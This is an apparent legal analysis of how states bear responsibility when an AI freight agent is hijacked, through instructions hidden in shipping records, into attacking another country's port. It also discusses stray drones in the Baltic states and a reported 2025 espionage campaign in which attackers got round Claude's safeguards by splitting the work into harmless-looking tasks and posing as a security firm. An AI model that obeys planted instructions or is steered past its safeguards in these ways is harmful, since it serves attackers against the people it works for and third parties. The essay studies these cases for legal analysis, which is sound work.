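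Articles 17 and 18 concern B's responsibility for something A does. Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act, and Article 18 covers a state that coerces another into an act that would be wrongful without the coercion. In each case, the directing or coercing state must know the circumstances. Both articles presuppose that A's government acted, willingly or not, but contractors who hide text in shipping records manipulate the software without involving any official in A.

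Hijacking the agent lets B use it without threatening A's government. The legal position would be different if B's ambassador told A's transport minister to use the agent against D's port or lose the country's gas supply in January. If the minister complied, A's government would have acted. If the threat left it no real choice, B would be responsible under Article 18 and A might have an excuse.

### Force majeure

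If a tribunal nevertheless treats the shutdown as A's act, A would probably plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to comply. A state cannot rely on this excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it assumed the risk. Force majeure never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm (a rule from which states may not depart, such as the ban on genocide), and it applies only while compliance remains impossible.

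*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) gives examples of how strict the test for force majeure is. In 1906 a French warship at firing practice accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, but France had been neglectful and paid reparation. Bombs that fall from a military aircraft in distress might qualify as force majeure if the crew could not have avoided the distress. In the lighthouse arbitration between France and Greece, the tribunal accepted the plea for a lighthouse that Greece had requisitioned in 1915 and enemy forces later destroyed.

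Albader then applies the conditions to autonomous weapons and rejects the plea in every case, though she concedes more to a state whose weapon is hijacked than to one whose weapon malfunctions. She accepts that a hijacking may be unavoidable even if it is foreseeable, because no system is completely secure. She also accepts that the deployer may be unable to regain control, and that the hijacking may be an external event to which the deployer did not contribute. But people have warned about hijacking for years, so she does not consider it unforeseen, and she argues that a state that chooses to deploy such a weapon assumes the risk that someone will take it over.

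That last step needs more support. Under the standard she cites, a state assumes a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication. Her analogy is the treaty that makes states absolutely liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, but those states accepted that liability in writing, and no similar treaty covers autonomous agents. If deployment alone were enough, a state that flies bombers would assume the risk of bombs falling from an aircraft in distress, which is one of the few accidents that might qualify. Part of her argument is a proposal that states adopt a framework making clear that they bear these risks. It is stronger as a proposal, because the deploying state, unlike the people its agent injures, can choose whether the agent is deployed.

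A known, unfixed weakness is a much easier case. Suppose a supplier warns A's ministry in March that the agent follows instructions hidden in shipping records. The repair would take the service offline for two days, so the ministry postpones it until the summer, and B's contractors exploit the weakness in June. A foresaw the event, could have resisted it, and helped to cause the situation by waiting. One can also fairly infer that A assumed the risk, because an official read the warning and kept the agent running.

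If nobody had known of the weakness, and the contractors had changed the keys and locked the ministry out, A would have a reasonable plea. Albader accepts that a state which merely contributed to the situation in good faith may keep the defence. The plea would then depend largely on whether A could still stop the agent, perhaps by asking the data centre in C to cut the power. If A could have done so within an hour but took two days to decide, compliance was possible for most of that time. If the ministry had never arranged a way to stop its agent, A could not rely on being unable to stop it, because the ministry's neglect would be part of the cause.

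Force majeure matters less than the amount written about it suggests. A needs no excuse for conduct that is not attributable to it, as Albader recognises, and on the tool view the attack was B's. The plea also adds little when D accuses A of carelessness. If A took reasonable precautions, there was usually no breach to excuse, and if it did not, its neglect defeats the plea. The plea is most useful where A owed D a result. For example, if A had promised by treaty to deliver D's medical supplies within three days and the hijacked agent sent them elsewhere, A would have broken the promise however careful it had been.

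### The deployer's own carelessness

The ministry's security decisions are A's conduct under Article 4, so attribution is simple. D would have more difficulty finding an obligation that required A to do better. In peacetime, no general rule requires a state to secure its software to protect foreigners, so D would probably have to rely on the duty to prevent harm to other states. A tribunal applying that duty would consider whether the ministry tested the agent against planted text, why a freight scheduler could reach another country's port systems, whether anyone was monitoring the agent, and how quickly they could stop it.

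Under the law of armed conflict, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States disagree about how far this duty binds countries that have not joined the Protocol. Reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but they do not have to predict every misuse.

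If a drone is headed for a region where the enemy transmits false navigation signals every night, meeting those signals is part of its expected use, and a review that tested it only with clean signals would be incomplete. The agreement among UN experts on safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, which Liivoja and Väljataga quote, supports this reading. A deployer could argue that a hijacking is misuse by someone else and falls outside the review, but that argument is more persuasive for a rifle that an enemy captures than for such a drone. A software update that changes how the weapon functions requires a new review.

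Article 57 of the same treaty covers the attack itself. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. Programmers can help meet these duties by building limits into the weapon. Stuxnet, for example, activated only where it found particular industrial software and had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. A drone might similarly disarm itself on leaving a planned corridor. A hijacker with full control could remove such a limit, so operators may also have to supervise the drone. If they can see it turning towards a town and can abort the flight, they have a duty to stop the attack even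 if a hijacker redirected the drone.

These duties help D little in the port case, because a freight agent is not a weapon and A was not conducting an attack, but they matter more for the drones.

A state that breaks a duty of care is responsible for its carelessness, but not for committing the attack. Albader treats the two as the same when she argues that the choice to deploy a weapon should itself make the state responsible if someone hacks it. Separating them is fairer, because a state that tested its agent and responded quickly would not be treated like one that ignored a warning for three months. The drawback is that D may recover nothing from A if A was careful and B never admits anything.

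### When the deployer is a victim or a company

A may have its own claim against B. On the French view of sovereignty, A could rely on unauthorised access, if writing text for an agent to read counts as access. On the Japanese view, A's claim is weaker if the agent kept scheduling freight while it attacked the port, because A may have lost little functionality. The servers are also in State C, so a claim based on territory would belong to C. A's position is stronger if it had to shut the agent down and run its freight by telephone for a month.

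Being B's victim does not give the deploying state a defence against D's claim. If a ministry ignored its supplier's warning, the state might have a good claim against B and still owe D something for its own carelessness.

If a private company in A deployed the agent, most of the arguments against A fail. The company's decisions are not attributed to A unless A's law gave it public powers or A instructed, directed or controlled it. Article 7 therefore does not apply, and A needs no plea of force majeure. D can complain only about what A's regulators and police did or failed to do. D or its port operator might also sue the company for negligence in a domestic court, which could be worth more than a claim against a state.

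The ministry cannot avoid responsibility by hiring a company to run its agent. Choosing the contractor, defining what the agent may access and deciding whether to read the security reports are still the ministry's conduct. The same applies to an army that buys its drones' navigation software, because Article 36 also covers weapons that a state acquires.

If the company's servers are in A, A can complain on its own behalf that B interfered with infrastructure on its territory. To recover the company's losses, A would bring a separate claim on behalf of the company as one of its nationals. Before A could bring that claim, the company would normally have to try any effective remedy in B's courts, though it might reasonably doubt that one existed.

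### The diverted drones of 2026

The closest thing to state practice on these questions comes from the Ukrainian drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states on their way to Russian targets. On 23 March 2026, one crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania, apparently during an attack on Russia's Primorsk oil terminal. According to OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Russian electronic warfare had probably thrown it off course, and Lithuanian radar did not detect it. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia's Krāslava district and another hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant without disrupting electricity transmission. Two came down in south-eastern Finland that weekend, and a third was found on a frozen lake near the Russian border.

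Ukraine apologised to the Baltic states as well as Finland, and said only that Russian interference was the most likely cause. On 31 March its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went much further. He called the incidents "entirely deliberate and targeted actions by Russia" and said Russia wanted to use them for its information campaigns (Krychkovska and Oliynyk, *Russia is deliberately directing Ukrainian drones into Baltic states*).

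The worst damage came on 7 May, when three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. One exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed in a field, and the third flew out again. Latvia summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires and delivered a formal protest. According to Meduza, the foreign ministry noted that the drones had entered from Russian territory and told him that Moscow was endangering the whole region by continuing the war. Three days after the strike, Sybiha said that investigations had proved the drones were deliberately diverted. The affair led to the departure of Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister.

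On 19 May a Romanian jet on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Estonia. Hallam (2026), in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, reports that a Ukrainian spokesman apologised for "such unintended incidents" and in the same statement accused Russia of deliberately redirecting the drones. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, blamed "Russia's war and provocations".

In June President Zelensky offered to send expert teams to help the Baltic states protect themselves from stray drones (European Pravda, *Зеленський розповів, як Україна може допомогти країнам Балтії із “блукаючими” дронами*, 2026). The incursions continued. On the night of 1 September, one drone entered south-eastern Estonia and another flew towards the city of Narva but turned back before the border (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*,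 2026). On 11 November officials warned people in all three Baltic states to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova reported that one alert covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes the attempts over Lithuania.

In early December Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, gave the fullest public count so far. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that the 39 entries occurred on 12 days, the latest on 27 November, and that six drones fell on Estonian territory. Herem's list of possible causes is less dramatic than Sybiha's account and includes human or technical errors in setting the routes as well as Russian electronic or physical interference. He could not confirm why a drone reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. He saw no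 reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, since Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets nearby.

### Russia's responsibility and Ukraine's

Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* analyses the incidents up to May and concludes that Russia violated Baltic sovereignty whether or not it meant to. Russian army units almost certainly did the jamming or spoofing, so Article 4 applies. The interference need only have contributed significantly to the drones' crossing the border. Russia cannot plead force majeure because its own interference helped cause the situation, and it cannot plead necessity or self-defence when the danger comes from Ukraine's lawful response to Russia's invasion.

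Intent matters more for the ban on force. Just Security considers the damage at Rēzekne and Auvere serious enough to count as force, but reads the Charter's ban on force "against" a state as requiring some purpose. Buchan would ask only what Russia should have expected. The difference may be small in practice, because Just Security would accept conscious disregard of a known risk instead of purpose, and the incidents in March had alerted Russia to the risk before May. It similarly argues that foreseeable but unintended incursions violated the law of neutrality, which protects the territory of states outside a war. It does not consider the incidents grave enough to be armed attacks, so the Baltic states could respond with countermeasures but not with force in self-defence.

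The analysis covers only Russia and treats the drones' Ukrainian origin as legally irrelevant. That is correct for Russia's responsibility, but the same reasoning could make Ukraine responsible too. Ukrainian forces launched the drones, and the launch was also a significant cause of the crossings. If a state can violate sovereignty without intending to, Ukraine's good intentions do not excuse it. Its right of self-defence justifies force against Russia but does not extend to flights over Estonia.

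Ukraine could reply that Russia was using the drones when they crossed the border, which is persuasive only if Russia was steering them. Otherwise Ukraine would need to plead force majeure, which states have long accepted for aircraft that a storm carries across a frontier. In March the plea was fairly strong. By November Ukraine could hardly call another incursion unforeseen, though it could still argue that the interference was irresistible. A tribunal would ask whether Ukraine had improved the drones' navigation or could have chosen routes farther from the border. The routes to Russia's Baltic ports run close to NATO territory, so it may have had few alternatives. If Herem's other explanation is correct and someone in Ukraine entered a route incorrectly, the plea fails, as it did for the French warship.

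None of the affected governments has publicly tested these arguments against Ukraine. OSW describes the Baltic governments as deliberately emphasising Russia's responsibility over that of a country acting in self-defence. Tsahkna told the Financial Times in June that stray drones were acceptable given the destruction of Russian refineries and bases, according to BlackSeaNews' *Глава МЗС Естонії*. That is a reason not to make a claim against a friend, but it does not imply that Estonia thinks it has no claim. Ukraine's apologies are equally weak evidence that Ukraine is legally responsible, because governments often apologise for accidents without admitting they broke the law. Latvia's protest was about Russia's war and the drones' point of entry, so it does not establish a rule about hijacking either.

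### Jamming, steering and full takeover

How far Ukraine might be responsible depends on what Russia did to each drone. Just Security notes that most reports point to spoofing rather than jamming, but even spoofing does not always send a drone where the spoofer wants. The table shows the consequences for a deployer that was using its drone lawfully.

| Interference | What determined where the drone went | The deployer's position |
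|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Its backup navigation or onboard AI | Its own design produced the route, so it needs an excuse for the crossing |
| False signals with no chosen destination | The false signals and the drone's reaction to them | Force majeure is plausible at first and weaker after each incident |
| Steering to chosen coordinates | The interfering state | The crossing is the other state's act, but the deployer may have been careless |
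| Full takeover of route, target and weapon | The hijacker | It is responsible only for failures to secure or supervise the drone |

The Rēzekne strike could belong in the first or third row. If Russia chose the oil depot as the target, it used a Ukrainian weapon to strike Latvia. Commentators have suggested that the drone may instead have carried AI that took over after jamming and mistook the Latvian depot for a Russian one. In that case nobody hijacked the drone, but Russia would still be responsible for interfering with its navigation, and Ukraine would have to explain how it tested software that selects oil tanks as targets near a friendly country's border.

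Ukraine had already armed the drone and sent it to destroy something, so even deliberate steering left part of the deployer's plan in place. In the port case, A had given its agent no hostile task, and B's contractors supplied both the target and the order to attack. A therefore has a stronger argument than Ukraine against attribution. It may have a weaker one on precautions, because a peacetime ministry can take its agent offline for two days to repair it, while a country under invasion may not be able to stop flying drones.

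## What host states must do to prevent and stop the harm

In the port case, State D may have a claim against State C even though C has only let a data centre operate on its territory. The claim would rest on due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop harm to other states. If C breaches that duty, it is responsible for what its own officials failed to do, while the attack remains the act of State B. D does not have to identify the contractors or show that B controlled them, which helps a state that can trace an attack only to a server.

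### From naval mines to the climate

On 22 October 1946 the British destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and Britain reported 44 deaths. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines but offered almost no evidence, and Albania replied that it had no navy. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice found the evidence too weak for such a grave charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown (*The Corfu Channel Case*, 1949).

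In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage mines in its waters did to British warships, even though Albania was not shown to have laid them. The Court inferred from Albania's close watch on the strait that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. It also held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Once Albania knew about the mines, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching British squadron.

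The Court considered whether Albania had time to issue a general notice to shipping or to warn the approaching ships directly. If the mines were laid on the last night before the explosions, notifying the shipping of all states would have been difficult and perhaps impossible. But a lookout post reported the British ships at about 13:00, almost two hours before *Saumarez* hit a mine, which left enough time to warn them. Albania attempted neither, and the Court held it responsible "for the explosions" and for the resulting damage and deaths. An omission can therefore make a state liable for harm that someone else initiated.

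*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the duty of due diligence to the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928 and to *Trail Smelter* in 1941. *Trail Smelter* concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause significant injury in another.

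In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the Court held that the Genocide Convention requires states to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, though not to succeed. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity depends on how far the state is from the events, how strong its political and other links with those people are, and what the law allows it to do. Belgrade did nothing, although it had closer links with the Bosnian Serb leadership than any other government and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk at Srebrenica.

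Under the same judgment, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if the genocide actually happens. By analogy, C would not be responsible if it ignored a warning and the agent then harmed no one. The judgment also bars a state from defending itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But the Court said expressly that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention and not laying down a general law of prevention, so D can use the judgment only as an analogy.

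The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the most recent authority, held that custom obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent. Whether a state has met it depends on factors such as its laws and how well it enforces them, the scientific information available, international standards, and the state's own capabilities. States may also have to assess risks in advance and notify or consult others. The Court added that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, even though their emissions are not the state's own acts, and C's relationship to its data centres is similar.

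The opinion's reach outside environmental law is less clear. In a February 2026 lecture announced by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Penelope Ridings, a member of the International Law Commission, asked whether the opinion could lead to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. If due diligence instead only describes how carefully a state must perform some other obligation, D would first have to find an obligation that C owed it, and *Corfu Channel* is the obvious place to look.

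### What the host must know

The server's location in C does not prove that C knew about the attack. The International Court of Justice rejected that inference in *Corfu Channel*, but added that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and cannot simply reply that it does not know.

D's safest course is to tell C. Under the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour*, which government experts agreed in 2021, a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful activity or someone has notified it in good faith, according to UNIDIR's summary. A useful notice would give the server's address, the times of the attack and a sample of the traffic. C can do little if D writes only that "an agent in your country" is attacking its port.

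C does not automatically know what the data centre's staff know. Albania's lookouts worked for the state, but a technician at a private company does not, so C learns nothing if the technician notices odd traffic and tells nobody in government. If the technician reports it to the national cyber agency and nobody reads the message over a holiday weekend, D can reasonably argue that C knew or should have known.

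Whether "should have known" is enough is disputed. *Corfu Channel* is weaker authority for it than often supposed, because the Court concluded that Albania did know. *Bosnian Genocide* supports it more clearly, since the duty to prevent arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told the International Law Commission that the duty has historically required the vigilance of a good government as well as a response to actual notice. He also thinks that as technology improves, a state should be expected to know more. New Zealand, by contrast, said in 2020 that if a binding duty exists for cyber operations at all, it should require actual knowledge.

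The wider standard would give D only limited help when an agent is hijacked, because a compromised freight agent still sends messages to ports all day and an outside observer would have trouble telling that anything had changed. C should have known only if it overlooked something specific, such as the unread report.

### How serious the harm must be, and whose act it was

The environmental rule covers only significant harm, and the Tallinn Manual requires serious adverse consequences. *Corfu Channel* sets no such threshold. Oyarzábal notes that several states in the climate proceedings wanted due diligence to apply without a threshold. The disagreement would matter if the agent had only cancelled a few bookings in D, but a port's loss of 100 million dollars should meet any of these thresholds.

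The United Nations text creates a less obvious difficulty because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which in general only states commit. The experts said that a host should not let a non-state actor commit them either, but a hacker who works for no government doesn't breach international law by closing a port. Read strictly, the text would let C ignore a criminal gang, and C wouldn't have to act until D proved B's role.

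The underlying duty cannot depend on proof that a state carried out the attack. In *Corfu Channel* nobody knew who had laid the mines, so the Court could not have required such proof. A more sensible test is whether the act would violate D's rights if a state had done it. C can then respond to the attack while investigators are still working out who is behind it.

### What the host must do

C must take the steps that a reasonable state with its capabilities would take. Under the 2021 report, as UNIDIR summarizes it, states should take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, whether it starts in their territory or only passes through it. They are not expected to monitor everything on their networks.

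Most governments can order a data centre to disconnect one server. This is harder if the agent shares its hardware with a hospital's records, or if C's law requires a court order. C might also hesitate because the server belongs to A's ministry, and one state's government property can be immune from seizure in another. Then C can block the agent's connection to D's port without seizing anything, and telephone A, which can stop the agent.

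Poor countries have less capacity than rich ones to prevent and stop harm from their territory. The African Union's common position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, points to developing countries' limited resources and expertise and calls for international cooperation to help them meet the due diligence obligation. In a UN debate in July 2026, Colombia appeared to put more emphasis on equal application. It wanted the obligation to apply to all states, whatever their level of technological development, with technical help for those that cannot detect misuse of their territory.

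The two positions are compatible if the duty is the same for every state and only the expected measures vary. Albania could not have cleared a minefield with its few launches and motor boats, but it could have sent a signal to the British ships. A state that lacks the skill to remove an agent can still pass on a warning, ask another state for help, or let D's technicians contact the data centre.

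### Acting before anything happens

It is less clear whether C must act before it knows of a particular attack. The climate opinion supports a duty to act in advance, because states are expected under environmental law to regulate dangerous activities and assess their risks. *Bosnian Genocide* requires action once there is a serious risk, while *Corfu Channel* requires a state to respond only to what it knows.

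Oyarzábal advises against using environmental law as a template for other fields, because its procedures are unusually detailed and the Commission has adapted due diligence to each subject it has dealt with. He suggests separating three ideas that courts often merge. The no-harm rule is the broad foundation, the prevention principle applies it to environmental risk, and due diligence is the standard of conduct for judging whether a state has complied. The duty to assess risks in advance belongs to the prevention principle, so D could rely on the standard of care in the climate opinion without claiming that C had to carry out an impact assessment for every agent on its servers.

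A full duty of prevention would also be hard to apply to data centres. A smelter always produces fumes, and the authorities know where it is. C may host thousands of agents, nearly all of them harmless, and cannot tell in advance which one a foreign intelligence service will hijack.

Still, a state that has made itself incapable of responding should not be able to use that incapacity as an excuse. If C has no office that receives foreign warnings and no legal power to order a disconnection, it will fail to respond every time. There is a good argument that due diligence includes this minimum preparation, and the climate opinion's emphasis on laws and enforcement supports it. Most of the sceptical governments would probably not accept such preparation as a legal obligation.

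### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

Some governments deny that states have a binding duty of due diligence for cyber operations, based on how the United Nations has treated the subject. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information and communications technologies. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, which closed five years of talks open to all member states, describes this norm and ten others as "voluntary, non-binding". During the final negotiations in July 2025, Digital Watch reported that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft kept so little of the discussion on due diligence.

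CCDCOE lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that have described due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. In its 2021 position, the United Kingdom argued that states would not have called it a non-binding norm if their practice had already established a customary rule for cyberspace. Israel made a broader objection at the July 2026 debate, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It argued that rules from physical domains do not carry over automatically, because data can cross several jurisdictions instantly, mostly over private infrastructure. Cuba also opposes automatic application, but it concludes that states should negotiate a binding treaty.

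On the other side, Germany, as quoted by CCDCOE, holds that the principle is widely recognised in international law and especially relevant to cyberspace because computer systems are so interconnected. The African Union calls it an obligation. At the July debate, the European Union listed it among fundamental principles and rules of international law, and Estonia also spoke of an obligation. South Africa said that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it.

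The case for a binding duty is stronger. The rule in *Corfu Channel* applies to territory in general, and existing rules usually cover new ways of causing harm without a separate custom. The ban on force, for example, already applies to cyber operations this way. The British argument would be decisive only if cyberspace needed its own rule. A voluntary text also does not cancel an existing obligation, since governments often repeat binding rules in political documents.

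The sceptics are more persuasive about the content of the duty. States have rarely accepted responsibility for failing to stop hackers, and governments that resist the rule have reason to worry that it would oblige them to monitor all traffic on private networks. Their objections are much weaker when C has received a good notice, can act, and does nothing. If the sceptics are nevertheless right, C's inaction would be unfriendly but lawful, and D could not claim compensation or take countermeasures against C for it.

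CCDCOE also mentions a proposal to treat due diligence in cyberspace as a standard of attribution. This would make a careless host state as responsible for the hijacking as if it had carried it out itself. C would then be in the same position as B, which planned the attack, even though C was only slow to answer an email.

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. According to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025), it added due diligence to its active programme in 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, covers the history of the concept and its use in several fields, including cyberspace. It leaves open whether due diligence is a separate obligation or a standard attached to others. She and Oyarzábal also think it is too early to say whether it is a primary obligation or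 a secondary rule of responsibility. Oyarzábal recalls that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, gave up on the subject because it could not find a method that worked across fields.

The General Assembly's legal committee began its debate on the Commission's work on 26 October 2026. According to *International Law Commission*, a page on Ridings's website, states have been asked for examples of their practice for her second report. In July, Switzerland read a statement to the UN on behalf of 33 states that named state responsibility and due diligence as one of five areas for further discussion. Germany and Canada both supported it, although they disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds anyone. The statement is therefore evidence that states want an answer, but it doesn't indicate what the answer is.

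### The hosts of one agent

A hijacking can involve host states besides A and C. Suppose the ministry's agent uses a model supplied by a company in State F, and B's contractors connect through rented computers in State G.

| Host state | What is there | What it is likely to know | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The server that runs the agent | Little before a notice, but the data centre has records it can check | Have the data centre disconnect the agent or block its traffic to the port |
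| A | The deployer | That the agent is its own, once someone asks | Stop the agent and cancel its keys |
| F | The model's developer | Almost nothing unless the company reports it | Ask or order the company to suspend the account |
| G | The relay servers | Least of all, since encrypted traffic may pass through for only minutes | Block the relay and preserve its records |

A and C have the best chance of stopping the attack. The ministry's failures are A's own conduct, so A answers for them directly rather than as a host. A is a host only if a private company deployed the agent or something else in A's territory contributed to the harm.

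If the agent sends every request to the company's computers, F could stop it wherever it was running by having the company suspend one account. But D has to know which company supplied the model before it can notify F, and the attacked service usually can't tell. If the ministry downloaded the model and runs it on the server in C, the company can't switch it off, and F would only have to pass on any information it has.

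By analogy with *Bosnian Genocide*, G would not be excused for doing nothing on the ground that the contractors would rent another relay in a different country within the hour. G's failure to block the relay might, however, have caused no measurable loss. Because relays are so easy to replace, D should notify all four states at once, since each could otherwise wait for the others to act.

B is also a host, because the contractors work from offices on its territory. If D cannot prove instructions, direction or control, it can argue in the alternative that B knew what the contractors were doing and let them continue. This could be D's most useful claim, because a government that funds and shelters hackers will have difficulty explaining why its police could not find them, even though it may not control their operations.

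### A notice at hour 6

Suppose the agent starts disabling the port system at hour 0, and the port loses a million dollars every hour until C disconnects the agent. D's engineers trace the traffic, and at hour 6 D sends C's cyber agency a notice with the server's address and a sample of the messages.

In the first version, C acknowledges the notice at hour 7, the agency checks the records with the data centre, and the agent is offline at hour 10. D has lost 10 million dollars, but C has probably complied with its duty. C had no reason to know of the attack before hour 6, and four hours is a reasonable time to confirm that a foreign government's server is attacking a port. If C disconnected machines whenever a foreign state complained, without checking first, it would soon be cutting off dissidents and newspapers.

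In the second version, the agent goes offline at hour 72. C is again not responsible for the first 6 million dollars in losses. The losses after the notice come to 66 million, and D will argue that a diligent state would have prevented about 62 million of them by acting at hour 10. Whether C breached its duty depends on what it did between the notice and hour 72.

If the notice lay in an inbox because the agency does not work at weekends, C has a weak defence. If the agency went to a judge at hour 9 and the judge refused an order until hour 70, C's defence is hardly better, because courts are state organs and a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. D may have to accept some judicial control as reasonable, but not a wait of two and a half days for an emergency order. C has a stronger defence if the agent kept restarting on other machines and technicians spent three days trying to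 stop it, because due diligence does not require C to succeed.

C could also have taken smaller steps earlier. As in *Corfu Channel*, it may have had time to give a warning even if it had no time for a complete solution. At hour 7, C could have told A's ministry that the ministry's agent was attacking a port, and asked the data centre to block that one connection. If C did neither while it waited for the court, D can claim that these omissions alone breached the duty.

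Suppose the data centre reports the planted text to C's agency six hours before the agent reaches the port, so C learns of the attack before D does. C must then warn D, as Albania should have warned the British ships. This duty applies even if D never sent a notice, because a notice is only one way for C to learn of the attack.

### Knowing assistance

C's legal position would be much worse if it had helped B. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that aids or assists another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to facilitate the wrongful act, and that the help must contribute to it.

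In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court distinguished complicity from a failure to prevent. Complicity requires a positive act of help and knowledge of the relevant facts. A state can fail to prevent a crime by doing nothing, and awareness of a serious danger is enough for the duty to prevent to apply. The Court was discussing genocide, but the same distinctions apply to the port.

If C receives D's notice and ignores it for three days, it has failed in due diligence, but merely leaving the power on does not amount to assisting B. Suppose instead that C's communications ministry owns the data centre, and an official who knows that B is behind the agent's attack on D gives the agent a faster connection so that it can finish the attack. Article 16 then applies, because C has helped B knowingly and with the aim of furthering the attack.

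Many cases would fall between these two. A state-owned data centre might renew the hosting contract because nobody told its sales department about the notice. The renewal is a positive act that keeps the agent running, but the staff who renewed the contract did not mean to help B. D would do better to treat the renewal as evidence that C failed to act on what it knew.

The commentary mentions an older version of the same problem. After American aircraft bombed Tripoli in 1986, Libya blamed the United Kingdom for letting some of them take off from British bases. Unlike a government that grants the use of an airfield for a raid, a government whose general laws allow anybody to rent a server has not made a specific decision about an attack on D.

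Article 16 covers only help to another state. If C assists the contractors and D cannot attribute their conduct to B, the article does not apply, however much C knew. D would then have to argue that C failed in its due diligence, or show that C itself directed or adopted the operation. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to clarify how due diligence relates to aid and assistance, partly because of disputes over arms transfers.

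### The Claude espionage campaign of 2025

The table is based on the assumption that the developer's state will know almost nothing, which can be checked against a case from 2025. In November of that year Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that a group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made a few important decisions. The group got round Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

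The spies set up the system themselves, so this was misuse of accounts rather than the hijacking of another party's agent. But the question of knowledge is much the same for the United States, the developer's state, as it would be for F.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Nothing in its report suggests that the American government knew of the operation earlier. It is hard to argue that the government should have known, because even Anthropic, which could see the accounts, did not recognise the campaign until September. To find it first, the government would have had to monitor Anthropic's customers, which the UN norm does not expect.

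Once the authorities had the information, they might have had a duty to warn the targets. If those included agencies of a foreign government that Anthropic had not reached, the United States could easily have warned them. Even for those who accept a binding duty, it is unclear whether international law required this, because states disagree about whether spying of this kind violates the target's sovereignty, though they would not doubt that an attack that shut down a port does.

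The campaign did give every state that hosts a developer notice of a general danger. On a strict reading of *Corfu Channel*, this changes little, because Albania knew of a particular minefield, not just of a general risk of mines. But if due diligence includes prevention, D could ask why F had not at least required its AI companies to report such attacks to the government.

A hijacked agent would probably be harder for F to discover than the 2025 campaign was. The spies used accounts dedicated to the operation, so Anthropic could find a pattern of hostile work. The freight agent's account belongs to a real ministry that has sent ordinary shipping requests for months, and the port attack might add only a few unusual ones.

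## Proving who controlled the agent

The trail from the port leads back to State A's transport ministry, and the evidence at first seems to confirm it, since the freight agent used the ministry's keys and wrote to the port in its usual format. The contractors may have done nothing except edit one shipping record three weeks earlier. Even skilled investigators from State D will therefore start with State A.

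Naval mines raised a similar problem, because investigators need more than the make of a weapon to find out who used it. According to the International Court of Justice (1949), the British first thought the mines in the Corfu Channel were one German type and later established that they were another. Identifying the type helped show what had damaged the ships, but nobody suggested that Germany had laid mines off Albania in 1946.

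### Four facts and the records for each

To hold State B responsible for the attack, D has to prove that the agent disabled the port system, that someone had hijacked the agent, who the hijacker was, and how the hijacker was connected to B. Different parties hold the records for these facts.

| Fact to prove | Most useful records | Who probably holds them |
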